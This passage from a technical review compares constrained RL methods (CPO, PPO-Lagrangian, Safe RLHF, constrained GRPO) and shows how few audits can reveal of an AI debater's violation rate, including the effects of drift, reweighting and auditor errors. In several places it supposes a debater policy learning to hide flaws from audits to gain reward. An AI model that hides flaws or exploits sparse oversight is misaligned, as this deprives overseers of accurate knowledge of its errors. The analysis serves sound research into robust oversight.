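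CPO's cost also depends on how it is implemented. On a task in which a car presses buttons, Ji and colleagues measured costs of 1.75, 3.65 and 3.30 times the limit for three implementations. In *SteinGate*'s experiments, CPO's cost stayed close to the limit or above it, and the Lagrangian methods also exceeded it. Together, these results favour PPO-Lagrangian for keeping to a limit on navigation tasks, but not by a reliable margin.

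All this evidence comes from tasks in which violations are common and the trainer sees every one. An episode in Safety Gym lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step usually costs 1, and the limit on total cost is 25 per episode. *CRAX* (2026), a newer and faster benchmark, uses the same limit. A robot at the limit is therefore unsafe in 2.5% of its steps. Ray and colleagues used batches of at least 30,000 steps, and at the limit a batch of 30,000 contains about 750 unsafe steps. These steps are not independent, since a robot that enters a hazard may stay there for many steps. Even so, the trainer sees far more violations per update than in the debate example, where 20 audits at a violation rate of 1% find an average of 0.2 flaws.

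### What each would do with 20 audits

None of these experiments used rare audits, so we infer the two algorithms' behaviour in the debate example from their update rules. Suppose first that the costs of the 980 unaudited debates are left missing.

At a violation rate of 1%, audits catch no flaw in about four out of five updates. CPO then measures a violation rate of zero, one percentage point below the budget. Every known cost is also zero, so the cost gradient b is zero. The line search can't detect an increase in cost, because it estimates the cost of any new policy from the same zeros. CPO therefore takes the full reward step, including any part that comes from hiding flaws better.

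When an audit finds one flaw, the measured rate is 5% and CPO may switch to recovery. The cost gradient then depends on a single flawed transcript, which may differ from the others in topic, length and style as well as in its flaw. The recovery formula divides by the size of the cost gradient, b, so the step reaches the limit on policy change even if its direction is mostly noise.

CPO might not need the recovery step for a large language model, but its ordinary update would be no better. For a transcript of 2,000 tokens (the units of text that the model produces), CPO would estimate that making each token about 0.04% less likely lowers the measured violation rate from 5% to 1%. A change this small probably fits within the limit on policy change. CPO would then treat the constraint as met and use the rest of the step to increase reward, even though it had only made one particular transcript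 less likely and might have hardly changed the true violation rate.

Even if recovery always worked, CPO would miss the budget. In the two-parameter example, an update with no caught flaw raises the violation rate by 0.8 points, and a recovery step lowers it by one point. These changes balance when audits catch a flaw in about 44% of updates, which happens at a violation rate of about 3%. With 20 audits, budgets of 0.1% and 3% would produce exactly the same updates, because a measured rate of 0% is below both and a measured rate of 5% is too far above either to correct in one step. CPO would in effect become CRPO, an algorithm tested in *CRAX* that has no multiplier and takes a reward step when the estimated cost is within the limit and a cost step when it is not.

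PPO-Lagrangian handles the budget better because λ carries over from one update to the next. Under the basic rule with a 1% budget, an update with no caught flaw lowers λ by 0.01η, and one with a single caught flaw raises it by 0.04η. These changes cancel on average when the true rate is 1%, but λ keeps rising when it is 3%. If λ stays bounded, the measured rate must average at most 1% over a long run.

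But in the four updates out of five without a caught flaw, even a well-chosen λ multiplies a cost advantage of zero, so the policy is updated on reward alone. Dividing by 1 + λ shrinks this update to about 2% of its usual size at λ = 50, although an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size, may restore much of it. Only the remaining updates can train the policy to avoid flaws. In those updates, a debate that fails its audit carries a penalty of λ/q = 2,500, or about 49 after the division, while the reward advantages of all the debates shrink by a factor of 51.

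With plain gradient steps, the rare large penalties and the frequent small rewards would average out correctly over many updates. PPO's clipping prevents this, because once a pass over the batch has made the tokens of the flawed transcript 20% less likely, the objective stops lowering their probability, whether the penalty was 2,500 or 5,000. Raising λ may therefore strengthen the correction much less than the formula implies.

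If the cost critic learned to recognise flawed arguments, it would assign a cost advantage to every debate in the batch, including the unaudited ones. Updates without a caught flaw would then still discourage flaws that resemble those caught earlier. CPO could use the same advantages to estimate b, much as it used a learned failure predictor for robots. A separate cost model trained on past audits could be used instead of the critic. In Safety Gym, however, the cost critic learned from at least 30,000 labelled steps per update, and here it would get 20 labels, nearly all of them zero.

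## How Safe RLHF adapts the multiplier for a language model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a cost model before reinforcement learning starts and uses it to score every response, so no costs are missing. The paper applies this method to a chatbot with seven billion parameters. The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and PPO trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Safe RLHF adds a limit on harm and an adaptive multiplier to enforce it.

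### Separate labels for help and harm

Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately because the two can conflict. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. An annotator asked only to pick the better response would have to decide how much each quality counts. Annotators first checked whether each response was safe in all of 14 categories of harm, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

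Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Training on those overall preferences with ordinary RLHF made the chatbot notably more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. If its scores for two responses are R₁ and R₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A cost model needs a fixed point that separates safe responses from harmful ones, because a constraint has to refer to a definite level of harm. The cost model C therefore learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together, by minimising

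−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

where y₁ is the more harmful response of a pair and y₂ the less harmful one. Each s is +1 if annotators labelled the response harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term trains the model to give the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, as if annotators had compared each response with an imaginary one exactly on the border.

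In the conference version of the paper, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested a cost model trained on the rankings alone. It got 55.4% of safety labels right, against 95.6% for the full cost model, and no threshold could separate its scores for safe and harmful responses. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly, against 74.5% for the full model.

### From every response to the average

Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead. The constraint is J_C ≤ 0, where J_C is the average cost minus the budget.

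Limiting only the average cost allows safe responses to offset harmful ones. With a budget of −3, a chatbot could give responses with a cost of −5 nine times out of ten and responses with a cost of 15 the rest of the time. If the lowest possible cost were −10, as many as 70% of responses could be harmful, with costs just above zero. The chatbot could also offset harmful responses by lowering the cost of its safe ones further.

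A cap on the violation rate rules out this trade, because every debate without a flaw costs exactly 0. But the cap counts a trivial flaw and a disastrous one equally, while the average cost gives more weight to responses the cost model rates as more harmful.

### The update rule and the three rounds

After each batch, Safe RLHF changes the multiplier by

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C

where α is a learning rate. This is a gradient step on the logarithm of λ, and the extra factor of λ appears because the slope of λJ_C with respect to ln λ is λJ_C. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero without the maximum in the basic rule.

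Safe RLHF computes J_C as a moving average of the cost model's scores, which smooths out differences between batches. Each processor's batch contained two responses to each of 16 prompts, so one processor alone supplied 32 scores, compared with 20 audits per update in the debate example.

The policy update is essentially PPO-Lagrangian with an added penalty on the chatbot's KL divergence from its starting model. Half of this penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost. Because the weights on reward and cost add up to 1, changing λ does not change the strength of the penalty.

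Dai and colleagues repeated the whole process three times with these settings:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Labelled pairs of responses | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |

In each round, annotators labelled new responses and the team trained new reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that worked. As the chatbot improved, the share of pairs in which both responses were harmful fell from 44% in the first round to 6% in the third.

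### Results against fixed weights

Human evaluators judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses harmful, and 2.45% of the model's responses after the third round. Dai and colleagues also computed Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. The model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness when humans judged the comparisons, and 245 and 268 when GPT-4 did. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 238 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

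These figures from 2023 describe the whole process, including new labels and prompts in every round, so they do not isolate the effect of the multiplier. A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating it. The team trained chatbots on the reward minus a weighted cost, using fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and GPT-4 compared each chatbot with the starting model. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better than the other weights did, but produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

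This result needs explaining, because the zero duality gap implies that a fixed weight can reach the same trade-off between average reward and average cost. The best fixed weight may have been one the team did not try, such as 1.5 or 3. Alternatively, a changing weight may help in a short training run by penalising harm heavily at first and then leaving more room for helpfulness.

The training curve for the first round, which covers about 300 steps, fits the second explanation because λ is smaller once the chatbot meets the constraint. But the comparison does not show that every fixed-weight method is worse, and Pandit and colleagues later got better results with a fixed hinge penalty.

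### Why a small multiplier recovers slowly

The factor of λ in the update makes the multiplier slow to recover once it has become small. A small change in ln λ changes λ by λ times as much, so each step changes λ by about αλ²J_C. The reciprocal 1/λ therefore falls by about αJ_C per step, whatever the value of λ. If J_C stays constant, the number of steps needed to climb from λ₀ to λ₁ is

(1/λ₀ − 1/λ₁) / (αJ_C)

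The table gives the number of steps when α = 0.04 and J_C = 1. For comparison, it includes a logarithmic rule without the factor of λ and the basic rule with η = 0.04.

| Climb | Safe RLHF: ln λ rises by αλJ_C | ln λ rises by αJ_C | Basic rule: λ rises by ηJ_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 1 | 225 | 58 | 23 |
| From 0.01 to 1 | 2,475 | 115 | 25 |

Most of the delay comes from the factor of λ, since the logarithmic rule without it needs only 115 steps for the longer climb.

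A long safe period makes λ small. With the first round's α of 0.01, if the average cost stays 6 below the budget, λ falls from 1 to 0.1 in 150 steps. If the chatbot then finds a harmful way to earn reward and the average cost rises to 1 above the budget, λ takes 900 steps to get back to 1, which is three times the length of the first round's training curve.

The longer the policy has stayed under budget, the longer λ takes to respond to a new violation. Resetting λ at the start of each round limits this delay but does not prevent it within a round.

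A large multiplier can instead grow too fast. With α = 0.04 and J_C held at 1, λ starts at 1, passes 10 after 24 steps and 100,000 after 28. Normally the policy would bring J_C down long before that, but if it cannot, λ grows without bound.

A trainer could not copy these learning rates to the debate example, where J_C is the violation rate minus the budget. With a violation rate of 2% and a budget of 1%, J_C is 0.01, so each climb in the table would take 100 times as long unless the trainer raised α.

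### Errors in the cost model

Safe RLHF updates its multiplier using many cost-model scores rather than sparse measurements. Averaging these scores removes most of the random variation between responses, but not a consistent error in the cost model. On test data, the cost model classified 95.6% of responses correctly as safe or harmful in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. It ranked 74% to 76% of response pairs correctly.

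If the cost model misjudged safe and harmful responses equally often, its 14% error rate would lead it to classify about 16% of a chatbot's responses as harmful when only 2.45% were. The multiplier depends on the average score rather than these classifications, so small errors in scores near zero would affect it less than they affect the classifications.

Harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe are more dangerous. PPO rewards the chatbot for producing them, and as they become more common, the average cost score drops and λ falls. For example, the first round's chatbot could refuse to answer a question about the ideal murder weapon but still discuss suitable weapons in its refusal. Dai and colleagues collected new labels using prompts that exposed such failures, then retrained the cost model.

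Hidden flaws in debates would make this harder. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model tended to react to alarming keywords, and a subtle error in an argument may not contain any. There would also be fewer examples to learn from. With 20 audits per update and a violation rate of 1%, 300 updates would produce 6,000 verdicts and about 60 known flaws. In Safe RLHF's first round alone, annotators labelled more than 13,000 pairs in which both responses were harmful.

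### Primal-dual DPO

Safe RLHF trains a reward model and a cost model as well as the chatbot. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reduces the number of models to train from three to two by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

DPO relies on a formula for the best policy when training maximises reward r minus a KL penalty of strength β. For responses to the same prompt, β log(π/π_ref) equals the reward plus a constant, where π is the probability of a response under the best policy and π_ref its probability under the starting model. A policy trained on helpfulness comparisons therefore contains an estimate of the reward. With a multiplier, the same formula holds for r − λc, where c is the cost, and rearranging it gives

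c = (r − β log(π/π_ref)) / λ + constant

The constant cancels when two responses answer the same prompt. The method uses this formula as follows:

1. Standard DPO trains a first chatbot on helpfulness comparisons, which supplies r.
2. For the current λ, the trainer adjusts a second chatbot until the costs given by the formula fit the harmlessness comparisons.
3. The trainer samples N responses from the second chatbot and asks people M times whether each one is safe. These answers give an estimate of the average cost.
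4. The trainer adds a multiple of this estimate to λ, keeps λ between zero and a cap, and returns to step 2.

Du and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and the excess cost. The bounds hold if people's comparisons follow the same probability formula as in Safe RLHF, some policy has a cost strictly below the budget, and the trainer knows an upper limit for λ*. One part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds. Other parts shrink roughly as 1/√N and 1/√M, so halving them takes about four times as many responses and four times as many judgments of each. A final part depends on how well the comparisons cover the chatbots' responses. A second version of the algorithm removes this dependence by collecting new comparisons during training.

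The guarantee therefore accounts for the effort of human checks, but in their experiments Du and colleagues replaced human judgments with Safe RLHF's cost model, averaging its scores over a window of 128 responses. They started from a chatbot trained with the multiplier λ fixed at 2, capped λ at 10 and ran only 20 steps, which took less than an hour. λ rose while the average score was above the limit and fell once the score was below it.

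The adaptive version scored significantly better than the fixed-weight chatbot it started from. It scored below Safe RLHF's third-round chatbot on questions from the Safe RLHF dataset but did better than that chatbot on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The scores on both tests came from Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models.

When Du and colleagues raised the cost limit from 1.495 to 1.5, the average helpfulness score rose from −10.0 to −4.3. Such a small change in the limit should barely affect λ in 20 steps, so much of the difference may be variation between runs.

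### Convergence rates that count human judgments

A second theoretical method also updates λ from human judgments of safety. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses no reward or cost models. In each update, M evaluators compare pairs of episodes for helpfulness and harmlessness, and these comparisons guide the policy. The evaluators also judge single episodes as harmful or harmless, and these judgments adjust λ.

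For the faster of their two algorithms, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation of the constraint are both at most of the order of

1/√T + L√(log M / M) + γᴴ/(1 − γ)

Here T is the number of updates, H is the length of an episode and γ is the discount factor. L measures how much an error in the evaluators' votes affects the estimated reward or harmlessness. The last term arises because the method cuts off episodes that could continue forever.

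The middle term does not shrink with more updates. The method assumes a known formula that links an episode's harmlessness to the probability that an evaluator calls it harmless, and it inverts this formula to estimate harmlessness from the evaluators' votes. Because the formula is nonlinear, errors from a small panel do not cancel out over many episodes. For this term to shrink as fast as 1/√T, the number of evaluators per episode, M, has to grow like T log T. For 100 updates, that is about 460 evaluators per episode, up to a constant factor.

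Audits of debates avoid this bias if each verdict is correct, because the verdict is the cost itself and sampling errors average out over many updates.

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithms only on a simulated problem with 10 states, four actions and panels of 16, 64 or 256 simulated evaluators. With the faster algorithm, constraint violation fell at almost the same rate for all three panel sizes. Most of the gain in reward came from increasing the panel from 16 to 64.

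This algorithm requires comparisons for every combination of state and action. Even in the small test problem, a panel of 16 has to give 1,296 answers for each set of episodes. The second algorithm compares the current policy with a slightly altered one, so it needs fewer comparisons per update. However, it converges more slowly and was more sensitive to the size of the panel.

Both methods' guarantees apply to an average over training, and Du and colleagues' algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from all its rounds. Trainers usually want to keep the last policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that the last policy converges when predictive updates are added to both the policy and the multiplier.

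In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat constrained training as a special case of a broader problem. They tested convergence on a 70-million-parameter language model with Safe RLHF data, but measured the training objective rather than the safety of the responses.

### Multipliers in GRPO

Many trainers of language models now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds multipliers to GRPO. Its costs are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so each budget is a maximum violation rate, as in the debate example.

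The obvious approach is to subtract λ from the reward for each violation and then apply GRPO as usual, but the division by the standard deviation distorts the effect of λ. Suppose a group has ten responses. Five earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and there are two violations, one in each half. The standard deviation is 0.5 for reward and 0.4 for cost, and for the combined score it is √(0.25 + 0.16λ²). In units of their own standard deviations, reward and cost then have these weights in the update:

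| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Raising λ tenfold increases the weight on cost by only 3%. It mainly removes the reward signal from this group, while groups without violations still train on reward at full weight. When violations are rare, most groups have none, so raising the multiplier soon stops strengthening the penalty relative to the rest of the batch.

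Girgis and colleagues show that, with several constraints, changing one multiplier also shifts the balance between the reward and the other constraints. To prevent this, they standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them, so that each multiplier directly sets the weight of its own cost. They also scale the weights on the reward and costs to add up to 1.

In a simple grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while limiting two kinds of violation, stepping on lava and running low on battery, to 1% each. Separate standardisation made learning more stable. It also improved compliance with the constraints in a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, without reducing performance.

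Separate standardisation removes the scale of the cost. If one response in a group of ten has a known violation, its standardised cost is 3 whether the original cost was 1 or 50. In the debate example, this would cancel the division by the audit fraction and so prevent the very large penalties for caught flaws. But λ would no longer be the weight on violations in the original objective, which Girgis and colleagues acknowledge their method does not preserve exactly. Adapting λ may still lead to a value that meets the budget.

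Other researchers have since adopted the method. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses it for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. The models train in a learned simulation, which supplies estimated costs. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies the method to language models that make clinical decisions, where one serious violation is failing to refer an urgent case. The paper caps the safety multiplier at 6 because it would otherwise grow large and destabilise training, and reports the resulting safety levels instead of assuming that the constraint holds.

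These GRPO methods compute a cost for every episode they train on. If a trainer arranged debates in groups of ten and audited a random 2% of the debates, about 82% of groups would contain no audited debate. If 1% of debates contained a violation, audits would catch one in only about one group in 500. In the other groups, the known costs would be identical, and the policy would learn from reward alone.

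## What a few audits reveal about the violation rate

In the debate example, the trainer estimates the current policy's violation rate only from 20 random audits per update. The estimate is correct on average, but one update's audits are too few to show whether the policy meets a 1% budget. Pooling audits from many updates reduces the noise, but the policy changes while the audits accumulate. If the audits contain errors, even an unlimited number of them gives the wrong rate.

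### The estimator and its variance

If n audits catch k violations, the measured rate is k/n. The trainer gets the same number by weighting each caught violation by 1/q, where q is the audit rate, and dividing by the batch size. For example, if 20 audits in a batch of 1,000 debates catch two violations, 2/20 and 2 × 50/1,000 are both 10%. The weighted form also works when the trainer decides separately for each debate whether to audit it, so the number of audits varies.

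When debates are chosen for audit at random, each audited debate contains a violation with probability p. On average, n audits therefore catch np violations, so k/n is an unbiased estimate of p. Violations found by a targeted search don't give an unbiased estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that makes a model fail does not establish how often the model fails.

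A single audit result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n:

Var(measured rate) = p(1 − p)/n

With p = 1% and n = 20, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the rate. The table gives the chance of each result in one update.

| True rate | No flaw caught (measured 0%) | One caught (measured 5%) | Two or more caught |
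|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 2.0% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 16.5% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 66.8% | 27.2% | 6.0% |
| 4% | 44.2% | 36.8% | 19.0% |

With 20 audits per update and a true violation rate of 1%, about 82% of updates will have no detected violations, since 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. A batch with no violations is weak evidence that the policy is safe, because it is less than twice as likely at a rate of 1% as at a rate of 4%.

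To bring the standard error down to a fraction r of the true rate, the trainer needs

n = (1 − p) / (r²p)

A relative error of 20% at p = 1% requires 2,475 audits, which take 124 updates to collect. Safe RLHF's first round lasted about 300 steps, so one such estimate would take two fifths of a run of that length. Those audits would catch about 25 flaws, and the precision depends mainly on that number. At a budget of 0.1%, catching 25 flaws would take about 25,000 audits.

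Researchers who measure rare failures in finished models have the same difficulty. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model fine-tuned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failure, before or after fine-tuning. It took a few hundred thousand attempts in total to show that fine-tuning had made failures rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, for which plain sampling is computationally infeasible. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, make sampling more efficient by concentrating it on partial responses that look likely to end in failure.

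### What clean audits can rule out

Enough clean audits can rule out high violation rates, though the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n audits are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the rate at about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. The trainer needs about 300 clean audits, or 15 clean updates in a row, to bring the limit down to 1%. Twenty clean audits, one update's worth, rule out only rates above about 14%.

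A policy's violation rate has to be well below the budget to pass this test reliably. At a true rate of 0.5%, half the budget, 300 audits are all clean only 22% of the time, compared with 74% at a true rate of 0.1%. If one audit finds a violation, the trainer needs about 475 audits in total to reach the same conclusion, or about 630 if two do.

Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this practice and warns that it can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example in which using the rule's cautious upper limit made a disorder look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct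 negative results. Using the upper limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the paper's best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

The same mistake is possible when updating the penalty multiplier λ. If the trainer used the upper confidence limit as the measured violation rate, a batch of 20 audits with no violations would count as a 15% rate, and λ would rise whether or not the audits found violations. The limit is better suited to deciding whether to release a finished policy.

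Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior, a judgment made beforehand of how likely each rate is. Suppose the trainer's prior carries the same weight as 100 earlier audits that found one violation. A clean batch of 20 audits then gives an estimate of 1/120, or 0.83%, and a batch with one violation gives 2/120, or 1.67%. These estimates are more plausible than the batches' raw rates of 0% and 5%, but they come mostly from the prior. Even with priors meant to be neutral, the 95% upper limit after 20 clean observations can be anywhere from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on the prior.

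Clean results from a language model can also be misleading because one response to each question is weak evidence of what the model does when asked repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. A judge model classified Llama-3.1-8B's most probable response as harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When Llama-3.1-8B generated 10,000 random responses to each request, the judge classified at least one as harmful for 74% of the requests.

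### Pooling audits while the policy changes

The obvious way to get 300 or 2,475 audits is to keep the old ones, which works well for a fixed collection of episodes. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) selects recorded episodes for training a robot, using 200 random labels recording only whether an episode exceeded its cost budget. It certifies a selection only if an exact test supports the claim that at most 25% of it is unsafe. The chance of certifying a selection that exceeds this limit is at most 10%. In the main experiment, it certified selections for four of the 15 tasks. All 200 labels stay relevant because the collection never changes, but the certificate covers only the data, not the policy trained on it.

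In the debate example, the policy changes at every update, so an audit from 50 updates ago describes an earlier policy. Old audits overstate the current violation rate if a rise in λ has since reduced the flaws, and understate it if the debater has just found a new way to hide flaws that increases its reward.

Suppose the violation rate rises steadily and the trainer averages the audits from the latest k updates. The average lags behind the current rate by (k − 1)/2 times the rise per update, and its standard error is about 2.2/√k percentage points. A longer window reduces the noise but increases the lag. For rates near 1%, the table shows the windows with the smallest combined error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lag and the squared standard error. All figures except the window are in percentage points.

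| Rise per update | Best window | Lag | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 74 updates | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 30 updates | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 updates | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Even when the rate takes 50 updates to climb from 1% to 2%, the best average is typically wrong by half the budget.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) analyses this trade-off for any average that changes over time. If the average moves by at most Δ per period, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the resulting error to Δ^(1/3). The table follows this pattern. When the drift is 20 times faster, the best window is about a seventh as long and the error is 2.6 times as large.

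The trainer doesn't know the drift in advance, so Han and colleagues also provide a method that chooses the window from the data. It compares averages over windows of different lengths and avoids a long window if its average differs from a shorter window's by more than noise can explain. They prove that the method's error is within a logarithmic factor of the best window's. When violations are rare, however, the allowance for noise is large relative to the violation rate. With 600 audits and 95% confidence, one term of the allowance is 8 ln(40)/(3 × 599), or 1.6 percentage points, so the method would miss a rise from 1% to 2%.

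### Reweighting old audits

Instead of discarding old audits, a trainer can correct them for the change in policy. Importance sampling multiplies each old verdict by

w = π_new(transcript) / π_old(transcript)

and averages the results. A flawed transcript counts for more if the new policy is more likely to write it, and for less if the new policy is less likely to. The estimate is unbiased if the old policy had some chance of producing every flawed transcript that the new one can produce. It needs no new audits, because the trainer can compute both probabilities by running the two policies over the saved text.

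The weight w can become very large because it is a product of one ratio for every token. If the new policy makes each token of a 2,000-token transcript 1% more likely, w is 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million. A widely used training framework, verl, limits the logarithm of such weights to 20, which allows a weight of about 485 million. Preliminary experiments in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) often hit that limit. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also reports that training directly on whole-response probabilities is usually intractable because they have a large range and high variance.

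The effective sample size measures the damage. It is the number of fresh samples that would give an equally precise estimate. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that n old samples are worth at most n × e^(−KL) fresh ones, where KL is the divergence of the new policy from the old one over whole episodes. For 300 old audits of 2,000-token transcripts, this gives:

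| KL divergence per token | KL divergence per transcript | 300 old audits are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 246 fresh audits |
| 0.001 | 2 | 41 fresh audits |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.01 fresh audits |

Reweighting therefore helps when the policy has barely moved or the transcripts are short. CPO usually limits the divergence between successive policies to 0.01, averaged over states. If each token is a step, one update at that limit could produce a divergence of about 20 over 2,000-token transcripts, which would make every earlier audit useless. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a training run with a 600-million-parameter model in which the effective sample size fell below half at step 11. That figure treats each token separately, and weights for whole transcripts vary far more.

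Trainers often cap large importance weights. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), the main problem with importance sampling is its variance in finite samples, and capping reduces the variance but adds bias. This bias is dangerous when estimating a violation rate. The largest weights belong to transcripts that the new policy has become much more likely to write, so capping them undercounts the flaws that are spreading fastest.

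These limits apply to averages in general, but the violation rate is a special case because sound transcripts contribute zero whatever their weight. Only the weights of flawed transcripts matter. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derive the sample size for such rare events. In the debate example, their result implies that the trainer needs about

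(1/p) × eᵐ

old audits, where m is the average of ln w over the new policy's flawed transcripts. This holds when ln w does not vary much among them. If the policy has not changed, m is zero and the formula gives 100 audits, enough to expect one catch at a rate of 1%. If flawed transcripts are typically e² times as likely under the new policy, it gives about 740.

When the policy has become safer, m can be negative, and old audits can be more informative than fresh ones. Suppose the violation rate has fallen from 4% to 1% because every kind of flawed transcript has become a quarter as likely. Each violation caught in the old audits then has a weight of 1/4, but there are four times as many as the same number of fresh audits would catch, so the standard error is half as large. Angell and colleagues use this effect deliberately by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harmful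 responses, then reweighting the results to estimate the original model's rate. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Reweighting fails when the new policy produces flaws that the old one almost never produced. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on coding tasks with several kinds of failure. On one task, the sample they reweighted contained none of the target model's failing programs, and the estimate was about 77 times too low. On another, a single rare failure dominated the estimate and made it 11 times too high. A debater that invents a new way to hide flaws would create the same problem, and the reweighted audits would not reveal it.

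Ma and colleagues lower an episode's chance of being reused as it ages, halving its priority after a set number of steps. This improved training on tasks such as web search, where reuse without the age discount made results worse. When used to estimate a violation rate, an age discount avoids extreme weights but, like a sliding window, trades lag against noise.

### When audits make mistakes

So far, every audit has been correct. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of flawed transcripts that an audit flags, and let f be the false-positive rate, the share of sound transcripts that it flags by mistake. The measured rate then averages

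sp + f(1 − p)

A multiplier that brings the measured rate to 1% may therefore leave the true rate somewhere else:

| Sensitivity s | False-positive rate f | True rate when the measured rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1% |
| 60% | 0% | 1.67% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.84% |
| 87.1% | 3.2% | impossible |

The last row uses the error rates of a real classifier from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which judged whether two comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. An audit of debates with the same error rates would flag 3.2% of transcripts even if none had a flaw. A policy could meet a 1% budget only by learning to avoid false alarms. Otherwise, λ would rise without limit. With a step size of η = 5, λ would rise by at least 0.11 per update on average, and the growing penalty would fall largely on sound debates.

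If the trainer knows s and f, the Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects the average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

If audits catch 60% of violations and raise no false alarms (s = 0.6, f = 0), one catch in 20 audits gives an estimated violation rate of 8.3% after correction, instead of 5%. The correction removes the bias but adds noise, so estimating a true rate of 1% with a relative error of 20% takes about 4,140 audits instead of 2,475. With the review classifier's error rates, a batch with no catches gives a corrected rate of −3.8%. The trainer has to keep these negative values, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small.

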